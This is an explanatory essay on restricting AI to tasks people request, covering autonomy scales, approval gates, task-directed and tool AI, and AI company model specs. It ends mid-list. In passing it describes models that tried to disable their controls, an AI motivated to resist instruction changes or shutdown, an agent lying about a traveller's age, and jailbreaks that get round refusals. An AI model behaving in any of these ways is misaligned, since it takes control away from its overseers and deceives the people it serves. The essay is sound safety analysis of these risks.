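# Limiting AI to tasks that people request, and the economic pressure to remove people from the loop

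## What does it mean for an AI to act only on request?

Most people who use artificial intelligence (AI) start it themselves, by typing a question into a chatbot or telling a coding program to fix a bug. The system works until it finishes, then waits. One proposal for keeping AI safe and useful would make this a rule. It says an AI should act only when a person has asked it to, and should check with a person before any important step.

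If an AI acts only on request, somebody has to think of the request, read the result and give consent. A system that skips these steps finishes sooner and costs less, so firms, armies and governments have a reason to drop the requests and approvals, and that reason gets stronger as AI improves. This raises three separate questions: whether the limit is a good idea, what pushes against it, and whether removing people can be justified. Answering one does not settle the others, since competition may lead people to abandon even a wise limit.

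All three depend on what counts as a request. An *explicit request* is an instruction from a person that names a task and, at least roughly, where it ends, such as "Translate this letter". *Open-ended delegation* also begins with an instruction, but gives the AI a goal or a role with no natural end, such as "look after my correspondence". The difference matters most for *AI agents*, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account, without a person directing each step.

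### Four powers over a piece of work

A person may have four powers over an agent's work. The first is to start it, by deciding that there is a job to do and when to do it. The second is to choose how the job is done. The third is to approve steps before the agent takes them. The agent halts at a point called an approval gate and cannot continue without the person's consent. The fourth is to stop the work once it is under way.

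Designers can hand over some of these and leave the others in place. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, took a single request, for help in understanding what generative AI had done to the United States economy since 2022. They then sketched how one agent, with the same model and the same software tools throughout, might handle it at five levels of autonomy, each of which they named after the user's role:

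- As *operator*, the user plans and searches, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises whatever the user points to.
- As *collaborator*, the user edits a plan that the agent has drafted, hands over the reading, keeps the data analysis, and can take back any part of the work.
- As *consultant*, the user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may no longer be able to edit its work directly.
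- As *approver*, the user sees the plan only for information. The agent comes back when it meets an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs consent to something consequential.
- As *observer*, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Across the five versions, the user first loses the choice of how the task is done, and later the power to approve the agent's actions. By the last version, the user can stop the agent only by switching it off. All five versions start from the same typed request, so an agent can act strictly on request and still leave its user with no control over it except an off-switch.

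Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a choice its designer makes, separate from what the agent can do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only do arithmetic has a great deal if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

Scales of this kind are old, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea machines remotely. The scales differ in where they place an AI that waits for a request. On one of the scales in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, an AI that takes on a substantive role "only when invoked by a human" is at level two, directly below an AI that works with people as an equal. A rule of acting only on request would keep AI near the bottom of that scale, however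 capable it became.

### In, on and out of the loop

People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely, but the debate over robotic weapons produced fairly exact definitions. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorts armed robots into three classes. With a human in the loop, the robot can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it can do both with no human input.

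Stated in terms of the four powers, these definitions apply to AI in general. A *human in the loop* has the power to approve, so the system cannot complete a step until a person has decided or consented. A *human on the loop* has the power to stop the system but not to approve its steps, so it acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. A person *out of the loop* has neither power while the system is working.

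These definitions don't cover who started the work. An agent that starts work unprompted can still have a human in the loop if it needs consent before acting, while an agent working at a person's request may have none. Under the proposal to limit AI to requested tasks, a person must both request the work and approve each step that matters.

A person's power over an AI can also exist only on paper. Human Rights Watch classed a weapon as fully autonomous if its operator was nominally on the loop but supervised it too little to make a difference. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots but thought oversight was worthless if the operator was "merely a rubber stamp". Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that can earn revenue after one simple approval from its user is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

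*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. The person's job was to prevent unintended harm in aviation, to authorise consequential actions in weapons policy, and to provide responses for further training in machine learning. Someone who uses an AI agent today can have all three jobs at once, in addition to the task they opened the program to do.

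Businesses use "human in the loop" even more broadly. In Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, the human may be someone who writes the prompt, takes over to enter payment details, or checks the finished work. Writing the prompt only starts the task, so it doesn't put a person in the loop by the definition above. Checking the finished work does so only if none of the work takes effect before the check.

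### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible advanced AIs in a similar way. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading-group summary of the chapter, describes four kinds. An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* acts on its own in pursuit of aims that may be very long-term. Unlike the others, a *tool* does not pursue goals. It computes a result and displays it, as a route planner does. Bostrom thought each kind could more or less do the work of the others, so the labels mainly describe how people keep control of an AI rather than what it can do.

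*Task-directed AI* acts in the world only to finish limited tasks set by a person. It is a genie with an extra condition. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, requires that each order can be completed with a bounded amount of effort and resources. Painting one car pink meets this condition, but producing as many pink cars as possible does not, because more effort would always produce more of them.

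A chatbot that replies to a message and stops is close to an oracle. It is also a *tool AI* in the broad sense of any AI that gives answers or performs a bounded function and leaves goals and decisions to its user. A coding agent is a genie. When told to fix a bug, it reads the files, changes the code, runs the tests, asks permission for some of these steps, reports back and waits.

Always-on assistants are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, explains that such an agent spends most of its time asleep. An event wakes it, and it works for a while, saves a record of what happened and goes back to sleep. Most agents run only when the user sends a message, but an always-on agent has an inbox that also receives events from timers, background jobs and other programs. Anthropic attributes the recent revival of these agents to falling costs and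 to models that are better at checking in with the user at the right time. On one benchmark of long coding jobs, its Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5.

OpenAI announced a rival product, dots, in September 2026 (*Introducing dots*), and by December it was promising assistants that "find ways to help before you ask" (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). A dot might find that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes another demonstration, in which a dot detected that its user was working through dinner, suggested two meals for delivery, and held the chosen order until the user confirmed it.

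Nobody requested either errand. The machine could start the work and the person could approve it, and Bostrom's scheme has no name for that combination. Keverenge lists other controls that OpenAI adds. Dots use read-only tools for research they begin unprompted, users can write rules that block an action or make it wait for approval, and a live view lets users watch the work and redirect it. Grace does note in the summary that there is only a fine line between a genie and a sovereign, and that even an AI that merely held down an office job would count as a sovereign.

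A defender of these assistants could reply that they do act on requests, namely the ones their users would have made. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, publicly predicted something like this. According to VentureBeat, she said the breakthrough will be assistants that understand people's goals and pursue them "without waiting for you to prompt them".

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a pure version of the idea in the comments under Arbital's entry. He imagined altering a genie that behaves safely when it consults a human, so that it consults the human only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the human would have said. Christiano claimed that the altered system would fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if the original genie would have failed too. That may be right about safety, but a predicted instruction is not an explicit request,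 because no person has given it.

It is also unclear how a system should decide that its help is welcome. *When Should the Agent Speak?* (An) surveys the research on always-on assistants and organises it around the rule that an assistant should act unprompted if and only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected downside of interrupting. Researchers have no shared, validated measure of success for training a system to follow this rule. The rule also leaves both estimates to the system, so the system, rather than the user, decides whether to start, even when that decision serves the user well.

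### One company's travel, three requests

The wording of a request can shift the four powers as much as the system's design can. Suppose a company has a capable agent with access to its bookings and payments, and gives it one of three instructions.

| Power | "Book me a cheap flight" | "Keep our travel costs down this year" | "Run the travel department" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | The traveller, for each trip | The manager, once; after that the agent, whenever it finds a saving | The agent, which decides what work there is |
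| Choosing the means | The agent, within one purchase | The agent, across fares, hotels and suppliers | The agent, including the rules that staff must follow |
| Approving steps | The traveller, before payment | The manager, for large or unusual steps | The agent, which also approves or refuses the trips of staff |
| Stopping | The traveller; the job also ends with the purchase | The manager; otherwise the end of the year | The directors, if the company can do without the agent |

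The request for a cheap flight is explicit. The agent still has to interpret "cheap" by guessing whether saving $40 is worth six hours in an airport. But it has only one ticket to buy, and the traveller sees the fare before any money is spent.

The date in the instruction about costs limits how long the agent works but not how hard, so the instruction only looks like a task. The agent could always reduce the bill further with a cheaper hotel, a stricter rule on taxis or one fewer conference, and Arbital's condition excludes goals of this kind. The manager also gave the instruction only once, in January. By June the agent may have started several hundred pieces of work, each in response to a change in fares or an employee's booking. She could insist on approving them all, but then she would be doing much of the job she meant to hand over. So she sets a threshold, and the agent does everything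 below it without her approval.

With the third instruction, the company hands over a role. OpenAI (2026) already sells a product of this general type, Presence, whose agents handle customer and internal workflows, use company systems, "take approved actions" and escalate. An approved action could be a refund that a person agreed to a minute ago, or one that falls under a general approval of refunds given last spring. A human is in the loop for that refund only in the first case.

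Requests can also come from machines. An agent that runs the department might ask a second agent to book a flight. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI", so on their definition the second agent is doing what its user asked. On the stricter definition, it has received no explicit request, because no person asked for that flight. In all three cases, though, a person asked for something at the outset. A rule that required only an initial human instruction would therefore exclude almost nothing, so a meaningful limit also has to address the scope of the request.

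People's power to stop an AI can weaken without anyone deciding to give it up. The directors are free to cancel the agent whenever they like, but if the employees who knew how to arrange travel have left by then, cancelling the agent also halts the travel.

### What would make the change worthwhile

Suppose the agent does the job well and the company saves a fifth of its travel bill. Money is good for what it brings, so whether the saving justifies the change depends partly on whether it makes anyone's life go better. Philosophers use the word *wellbeing* for how well a life goes for the person living it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of it into three standard families. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Desire theories hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, even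 if they never feel satisfied. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as friendship or accomplishment, are good for a person even if they neither enjoy nor want them.

These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same case. Suppose the company retires its travel manager on a generous pension, and she is more relaxed than before but misses work that she wanted to do and did well. The change may be a gain for her under hedonism and a loss under a desire theory. Under an objective list theory that includes both pleasure and accomplishment, the answer would depend on how much weight each is given.

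## Why limit AI to tasks that people ask for?

Requiring explicit requests takes time and money, and researchers have offered several reasons to do so anyway. They were mostly thinking of systems more powerful than an agent that books travel, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. But many of the reasons also apply to booking a flight, where they are often easier to judge.

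### Nobody has to write down human values

An AI that pursues long-term aims by itself, which Bostrom called a sovereign, would need aims that remain good however far it pursues them. Specifying such aims seems to require a full description of what people value, and nobody knows how to write one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first theorists of AI risk, favoured task-directed AI as easier to build, because a person supplies the aim each time. Arbital's entry gives the example of curing cancer. Explaining to an AI what would count as a cure, with no dead patients and no other bad side effects, is difficult, but it may be easier than explaining the whole of morality. The entry claims only a modest improvement, from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

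In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, the AI safety researcher Seth Herd (2024) proposes making instruction-following the central goal of an AGI, in a version he calls "do what I mean and check". The AI would learn what people usually mean by their words, rather than try to work out what they want deep down. Herd compares it to a good employee. If her boss tells her to raise sales of one product, she doesn't do it by taking customers from the company's other product. Even if she is certain that he needs a holiday, she asks before clearing his calendar. People could then work out what they want as they went along, and leave decisions about the far future for later.

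Christiano doubted that this avoids much of the difficulty. In the comments under Arbital's entry, he argued that an AI cannot obey an order like "do no harm" unless it can predict what its user would count as harm, and that an AI able to do that could also predict the user's instructions. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious AI could make a burrito without knowing what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. It would only need to avoid unnecessary side effects and report the large ones it expected, so that a person could check them. He thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build.

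Yudkowsky has the stronger argument in this exchange about burritos, but requests that affect other people are harder. Herd returned to the subject in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), where a commenter pointed out that AI companies already have to train their models to refuse harmful requests. Users get round the refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. The commenter proposes an AI that weighs the consequences for others before it acts, which requires a good grasp of human values. A request can therefore supply the aim, but it rarely states all the limits on how the AI may pursue it, so engineers still need to build some human values into those limits.

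### A limited task needs limited power

According to Arbital's entry, a sovereign can be expected to improve itself as far as it can, because any extra ability would help it pursue its aims. An AI with a bounded task needs only enough ability to finish, and its builders can try to hold it at that level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists some ways to do this: confining the AI's knowledge to one field, narrowing the range of actions open to it, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. For example, an agent that can only buy one ticket, using a card with a $500 limit, can do a limited amount of damage.

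A bounded task can still be large. Curing cancer has an end point, but it might take more ability than any human research team has. Yudkowsky wanted task-directed AI to be strong enough to change the world's prospects with a single well-chosen task. For tasks of that size, the limit on power gives much less protection.

A task-directed AI can also ask its user questions before or during a task. This helps only if the AI recognises that something is unclear, and it will not ask what the user means by "cheap" if it is confident in a wrong interpretation.

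The strongest objection to limiting AI to requested tasks is the human effort it requires. Christiano argued that if an AI needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision, the arrangement will soon become impractical. To decide well, the person may have to consult other AI systems, which in turn need people to make decisions for them, so the human effort could grow exponentially. This is a serious problem if a person must approve everything, but less so if approval is required only for a few consequential steps, although somebody must then decide in advance which steps those are.

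### Mistakes come to light between requests

When an AI finishes a task and waits, its user can check the result before asking for anything else. Herd bases a safety strategy on these pauses. People would ask the AI how it would interpret various commands, tell it to check with them before doing anything consequential, and shut it down for retraining if they disliked its answers. They could also tell it to help find its own faults, as long as it follows instructions at least roughly. The strategy depends on AI improving over months or years, and Herd concedes that it would look much less attractive if AI suddenly became superhuman. It also fails if the AI is already deceiving the people who question it.

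A year later Herd raised a more awkward problem. Suppose training teaches an AI to carry out the last instruction it received, which was to fetch coffee. If someone changes the instruction, the coffee doesn't get fetched, so a sufficiently capable AI would have a reason to stop anyone from changing it. That would defeat the purpose of the pauses. Herd's first remedy is to rank obedience to the next instruction above the current task. But an AI that has been shut down can't follow its next instruction, so this gives it a reason to resist being switched off. Herd ends up ranking three goals: shut down when told to, then stay open to new instructions, then fetch the coffee. He admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack", but notes that existing models handle several ranked goals fairly well.

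Even if an AI is perfectly obedient, people can't always see its errors. A ticket to the wrong city is obvious, but a flaw in a drug that the AI designed may take years to appear, and by then the user may have made hundreds of further requests that rely on the drug.

### Someone answers for the result

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, worries that advanced AI could spread the ability to create weapons and other dangerous technologies while separating that ability from "the social and legal systems grounding responsibility". At present, a person who wants a new chemical weapon has to find and persuade a team of chemists, any of whom may refuse or report the plan. Aguirre wants people to stay centrally involved in what an AI does and to make the important decisions. If they do, then whenever something goes wrong, a person will have made the decision, and courts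 and employers already have ways to hold people responsible.

A request shows who wanted a result, but it may not show who chose the means. Suppose a traveller asks for a cheap flight and the AI agent gets one by lying about the traveller's age. His name is on the request, but he neither chose the lie nor knew about it. Herd lists other gaps: how an AI tells its real user from an impostor, how it handles conflicting orders from a group, and who takes over if the person in charge dies or disappears. Where jailbreaks are common, the record may point to the wrong person.

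This argument therefore supports explicit requests, with people approving the important steps, much more strongly than open-ended delegation. A director who told an agent last year to "run the travel department" has decided almost none of what the agent has done since.

### Somebody wanted it done

If AI acts only on explicit requests, every task begins with something that at least one person is trying to achieve. This is a reason for the limit apart from safety. Aguirre fears that the current race will end with AI as a faster and cheaper alternative to people in the economy, in their thinking and eventually in control of civilisation. A great deal of work could then serve no human purpose. The limit would prevent this while still allowing AI to do an enormous amount of work.

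The rule excludes activity that nobody wanted, but it allows a task if even one person wants it. That does not ensure that the task is good for the person who requests it, let alone for everyone else. A fraudster, for example, wants his emails sent. Aguirre expects companies to use AI for addictive content tailored to a single viewer, who may well keep asking for more.

### What kind of AI would satisfy the limit?

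People who find these arguments persuasive have proposed designs that range from forbidding an AI to act at all to letting it act all day without a new request.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the case for tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to build an AI with good values of its own. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. His example was Google Maps, whose user can follow, change or ignore the route it displays. He described a tool as software with two steps:

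1. Calculate which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*.
2. Show the user *A*, its likely consequences, and other actions that also score well.

An agent has the same first step, but its second step is to carry out *A*. Karnofsky would let the AI use any amount of intelligence in the calculation, and perhaps a few harmless ways of collecting data, but would not let it carry out *A*. If the AI needed more data than that, it would explain what to collect and why. He accepted that people might skip some of these reviews once they had seen the steps work as intended.

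Yudkowsky had already argued, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes and finds vague, that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, for instance which knowledge to acquire. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay made a more practical objection with a joke in which a program works out the best way to bring about "peace on earth" and invites the user to press Enter. Two years later, only crickets are left alive. The user could have rejected the plan, but he didn't understand what he was approving. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds the economic objection that tools will come under pressure to become agents.

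Christiano's design does allow the AI to act. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he imagines an agent, Arthur, with an overseer, Hugh. For every available action *a*, Arthur estimates *E*[*r*(*a*)], the rating he expects Hugh would give that action after considering it at length. He then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh need not be present, and can supervise many Arthurs. The design rules out brilliant actions whose point Hugh would not see. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think are good, even where better ones exist.

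Christiano accepts this handicap mainly because he expects errors to do less harm. If engineers give an AI slightly wrong goals, it may work against its users and hide that it is doing so. But if Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur only becomes careless too, and someone notices.

Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur believes that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur will drive across, because crossing is 99% likely to be best. Hugh should therefore penalise a fatal crossing far more heavily than an unnecessary detour. When the stakes are high, Christiano would also have Arthur sometimes consult the real Hugh, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh would say.

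Yudkowsky feared that an agent searching for approval would find an extreme proposal that Hugh would approve by mistake and that would kill him. Christiano's essay suggests that Hugh's approval could also guide Arthur's internal steps, so that Arthur never looks for such mistakes. But Christiano lists as an open question whether anyone can build such an intelligent agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it. Like Christiano's altered genie, Arthur also acts mostly on predictions rather than explicit requests.

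*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questioned the common picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its goals, and proposed a large collection of AI services instead. Rohin Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) gives an example of how these services might work together. One service spends an hour producing a long-term plan. Another spends an hour carrying out the next step, then leaves instructions for whatever comes after. Each service may pursue a goal for its hour, but none works towards anything beyond that hour. A long enough chain of these services could still run a project for years, and requiring a person to request each service would be a separate choice.

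Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants the most capable AI to have no goals. Bengio and colleagues say that an agent needs intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have very little ability to act and no preferences about outcomes. One part of it generates theories that explain the available data. The other takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and estimates the probability that *Y* is true given *X*. In principle, only one probability is correct for each question, so the system can't choose an answer for its effects. In practice, it can only approximate that probability, and the team treats the resulting errors as an important part of the research.

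Bengio and colleagues would let this system answer scientists' questions and help them design experiments. They would also use it to check other AIs, blocking any proposed action whose estimated probability of harm exceeded a set threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives it a similar supervisory role. If an agent proposed to install a software patch, the predictor would forecast the likely consequences, and independent verification and operational controls would provide further protection. These checks only test whether an action is dangerous, so an agent could pass thousands of them while doing work that nobody requested.

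The design would also be fairly easy to undo. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and have another program carry out the answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which comes from Bengio's organisation LawZero and several universities, argues formally that the predictor can honestly forecast what agents will do without becoming an agent itself. The argument covers only the predictor, so someone could still build it into an agent.

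Aguirre's line falls somewhere else again. He objects to the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and would permit systems that have only one or two of them:

- An auction-bidding bot is autonomous, but it is neither general nor especially capable.
- A small language model is general, but it is weak and does not act by itself.
- AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is extremely capable at one thing.

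Aguirre thinks that systems with two of the properties would need more care, and that nobody should build one with all three, at least for now. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but, unlike a pet tiger, doesn't act by itself. He concedes that the boundary is hard to hold, because an AI that is both very general and very capable may be easy to make autonomous. When a tool does act by itself, he wants a numerical guarantee, such as the probability that it will fail to shut down, and a reason to believe the number. He would support these rules with limits on computing power and strict legal liability.

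Aguirre's rule and a rule of explicit requests give different results in ordinary cases. The bidding bot passes his test even if it starts work unprompted. A superhuman general AI with enough autonomy to run a long project might fail it, even if a person carefully requested the project.

### The papers against full autonomy

Two papers from 2025 argue for a more modest conclusion, that people should stop short of fully autonomous AI. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected claims about AI agents from research, marketing, surveys and news reports. They sorted the claims under 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy, and judged how each value would fare as users handed over more control. They distinguish five levels of autonomy, and at the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, developers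 decide which functions exist, and the system decides which to use and when. At the fifth, the system writes and runs new code, beyond limits set in advance.

Their main finding is that risk rises with autonomy. Errors build up over a series of steps, and an agent that can write new code may cause security breaches that its developers could not foresee. The team based this finding on careful judgement and did not measure the risks. They also conclude that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit", which seems inconsistent with their statement that assistance to users increases at each level. Even their example of a fully autonomous agent begins with a user's request. This fits their definition, which concerns control over the program and not who started it.

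Some supporters of this limit cite a false alarm from 1980, when American computer systems reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found that there was no attack. The example strongly supports having a person approve irreversible steps, but it is little evidence about whether a coding agent should write its own scripts.

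*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines full autonomy differently. On its scale, a level-one system achieves objectives that people set, a level-two system also adapts to changes around it, and a level-three system can develop its own objectives. A system is fully autonomous if it reaches level three without responsible human oversight. The agent that runs the travel department would probably count as level two, since the directors gave it its objective, but Mitchell and colleagues would call it fully autonomous if it wrote and ran its own software without constraint.

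Adewumi and colleagues give twelve arguments, of uneven quality. One of the better ones draws on experiments in which leading models, strongly nudged to pursue a goal, tried to disable the controls on them. A weaker one relies on a count of AI incidents in the press, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose above 600 from February 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared. It is weaker because far more people were using AI by then, and the count does not separate autonomous systems from supervised ones. Another argument, which does not depend on AI being unsafe, is that firms should keep human overseers even where full automation would be possible and profitable, because doing so is humane and gives workers a chance to learn new skills.

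One objection they consider is the Kantian argument that a truly autonomous agent acts on universal moral principles and so must be ethical. They answer that people are autonomous, yet have waged wars and discriminated against one another in every generation. This is a fair answer, but if human misconduct is a reason to distrust autonomous AI, it is also a reason to distrust the humans who would oversee it.

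### What if the person asking is the problem?

An AI that acts only on request can still do harm if people make bad requests. Herd counts this among the biggest problems with his own proposal, since the instructions "might be foolish, accidentally catastrophic, or deliberately malicious". According to Arbital's entry, the users of a task-directed AI face temptation every time they think of something new to ask for, whereas the builders of a sovereign face it mainly while they are developing the system. Bengio and colleagues warn that Scientist AI could also be misused, for example to design a biological weapon or plan a propaganda campaign.

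A system with good values of its own might refuse such people, or do something better instead. Shah argued that a superintelligent AI need not pursue goals of its own, and that researchers should look for safer designs that don't. A commenter on Shah's essay replied that designs which keep people in the loop inherit human weaknesses. People can be manipulated and corrupted, they cooperate badly, and their values drift. The commenter argued that an AI with the right goal would not have to depend on them.

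Shah asked where the right goal would come from, if not from the same flawed humans. The commenter suggested taking it from idealised humans, meaning roughly from what people would want without these flaws. Shah asked why real people couldn't stay in charge and choose to defer to their idealised selves. The commenter answered that somebody might corrupt them before they could make that choice, and that only an AI already committed to the idealised values could recover from that. Shah called this a good point and accepted that it was unclear whether an AI without goals of its own could do something similar.

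The commenter concluded that giving AI its own goals and limiting it to requested tasks looked about equally unpromising. That seems too even-handed for now. The objection compares real people with an AI that has the right goal, and nobody yet knows how to specify such a goal or confirm that an AI has it. An attempt to do so could fail, and a powerful AI with the wrong goal might resist correction. A bad person can also do terrible harm with an obedient AI, but other people may be able to stop him. They are less likely to succeed if he controls the most powerful AI in the world, and Herd notes that vicious people seem to be over-represented among leaders.

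Herd sees the limit as temporary. He hopes that people will use obedient AI to work out how to build AI with good values, and then switch to it. Aguirre also leaves open the possibility that people will later decide together to let machines run the world, if they become convinced that the machines would do it better and treat them well. Adewumi and colleagues want the limit to be permanent because they think some of their arguments for it will always apply. They are right about some of those arguments. Proof that an AI had excellent values would remove most of the worry about deception, but it would not help the people whose work and decisions the AI had taken over.

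## How could the limit be built, and where does it fail?

Engineers can try to hold an AI to requested tasks by building the limit into the software that passes messages to the model and carries out its actions, or by training the model to keep to the limit itself. The software is easier to inspect, and it still works if the model misbehaves. But it can enforce only what somebody wrote down in advance, and people don't state most of what they mean by a request.

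### Limits in the surrounding software

The simplest mechanism leaves the model idle until a person sends it a message. This controls when work begins but not when it ends. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has the model fill in a field in each of its messages showing whether it is ready to stop and hand back control. One message from a person can therefore start many hours of work.

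Engineers can also restrict what the model can reach. In computer security, the old principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the access its job requires. OpenAI applied it to agents in the 2025 Spec. Before a long task, the assistant and the user agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, the money, time and data it may use, and when it must pause for approval. OpenAI suggested recording the scope in a fixed format, with entries for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest finishing time, so that the software could enforce it. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The assistant replies with a list that includes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline for the bookings, and asks whether it is right before buying anything.

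A payment system can easily enforce the $4,000 cap, but writing a permission that lets an agent send only sensible emails is much harder. Permissions are therefore better at limiting the damage an agent can do than at keeping it to its task.

Approval gates can cover some of the rest, but someone has to decide where to put them. OpenAI thought it impractical to confirm every step, and warned that people would learn to approve everything if they were asked for too many trivial confirmations. Making more steps reversible is one way to reduce the number of gates needed. Suppose a user wants an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of promotional email. In OpenAI's recommended reply, the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first, and to archive the old messages instead of deleting them, so the user can recover any that were archived by mistake.

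The fourth mechanism is an objective that ends with the task. Arbital's condition, that an order must take only a bounded amount of effort, is hard to check in practice. OpenAI's 2025 rule is cruder but easier to enforce. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, and when it runs out, the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope. The timer works whatever the goal is, so it stops even an agent whose job has no end. But a manager who keeps renewing the scope without reading it has still handed over the job.

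### Rules of conduct

Training can limit a model's behavior in cases that no permission list covers. OpenAI's 2025 Spec comes close to a rule of acting only on request. It tells models to pursue only the goals that their instructions entail. They must not try to preserve themselves, gather money or computing power, raise OpenAI's revenue, or enforce the law. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say but must never contact the colleague on its own initiative. It must not even act directly to benefit humanity unless someone tells it to.

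OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". They need to understand what people intend and value to use good judgement where the instructions don't cover a situation. People keep their places in the chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both.

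*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's guidance on how far a model should go beyond its instructions. The guidance warns against two mistakes. One is following instructions only literally, which makes a model least useful in situations its users did not foresee. The other is privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces their judgement with the model's. OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant facts or to more time for reflection, and raise these where appropriate. For instance, it may point out that the user could regret an angry email. But it must not treat its forecast of what the user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". That seems to rule out Christiano's altered genie, which acts on predicted instructions.

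A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes a user who once asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse and now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the assistant places the order without asking or flatly refuses. The assistant should ask whether the user wants to make an exception or wait a little before deciding.

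Under the new Spec, the model should also get explicit and specific permission before it burdens the user well beyond what the request naturally implies, or affects other people in ways that go beyond social norms. In the previous version, this rule on side effects was at the highest level of authority, which no instruction can override. A user can now lift it with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz was sad about this, though he reports that the assessment he got from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, was that nothing changes in practice, given what users could already do.

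OpenAI added a top-level rule that a model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, pause or shut it down, even when it is confident that they are wrong. The model may object through legitimate channels, but it may not hide information or interfere.

Anthropic's constitution describes how its Claude models should think and behave. Mowshowitz says it emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action. The version published in January 2026 nevertheless sets a similar boundary. Anthropic asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the purpose behind them. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug, Claude should point out any others it notices, since the user presumably wants the whole program to work, but it need not fix them. Both companies want a model to notice things the user didn't mention, but to be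 much more cautious about acting on them.

These documents describe what the companies want. As 日本時事新聞 notes, OpenAI still says that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### Schulman's leash

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested a more demanding rule of conduct in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He assumed that researchers had made the most powerful AIs do basically what people intend. Even then, he thought, AI would come to outperform people at almost every job, which would give companies, and perhaps armies and governments, a strong economic reason to let it make their decisions. He therefore proposed building capable systems that limit their own autonomy. He called this limit a leash, though he admitted that the word is slightly wrong because the model itself enforces the limit.

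The leash would work in five steps:

1. The AI recognises that the action it is about to take is consequential. People would have to define this in advance. Schulman's examples are a transaction above a certain value and a decision that significantly affects someone, such as firing them.
2. It stops and asks a person for approval.
3. It explains its reasons for the action, along with the costs and benefits. If the person doesn't know enough to follow the explanation, the AI teaches them the background.
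4. It may give the person a quiz to check that they have understood.
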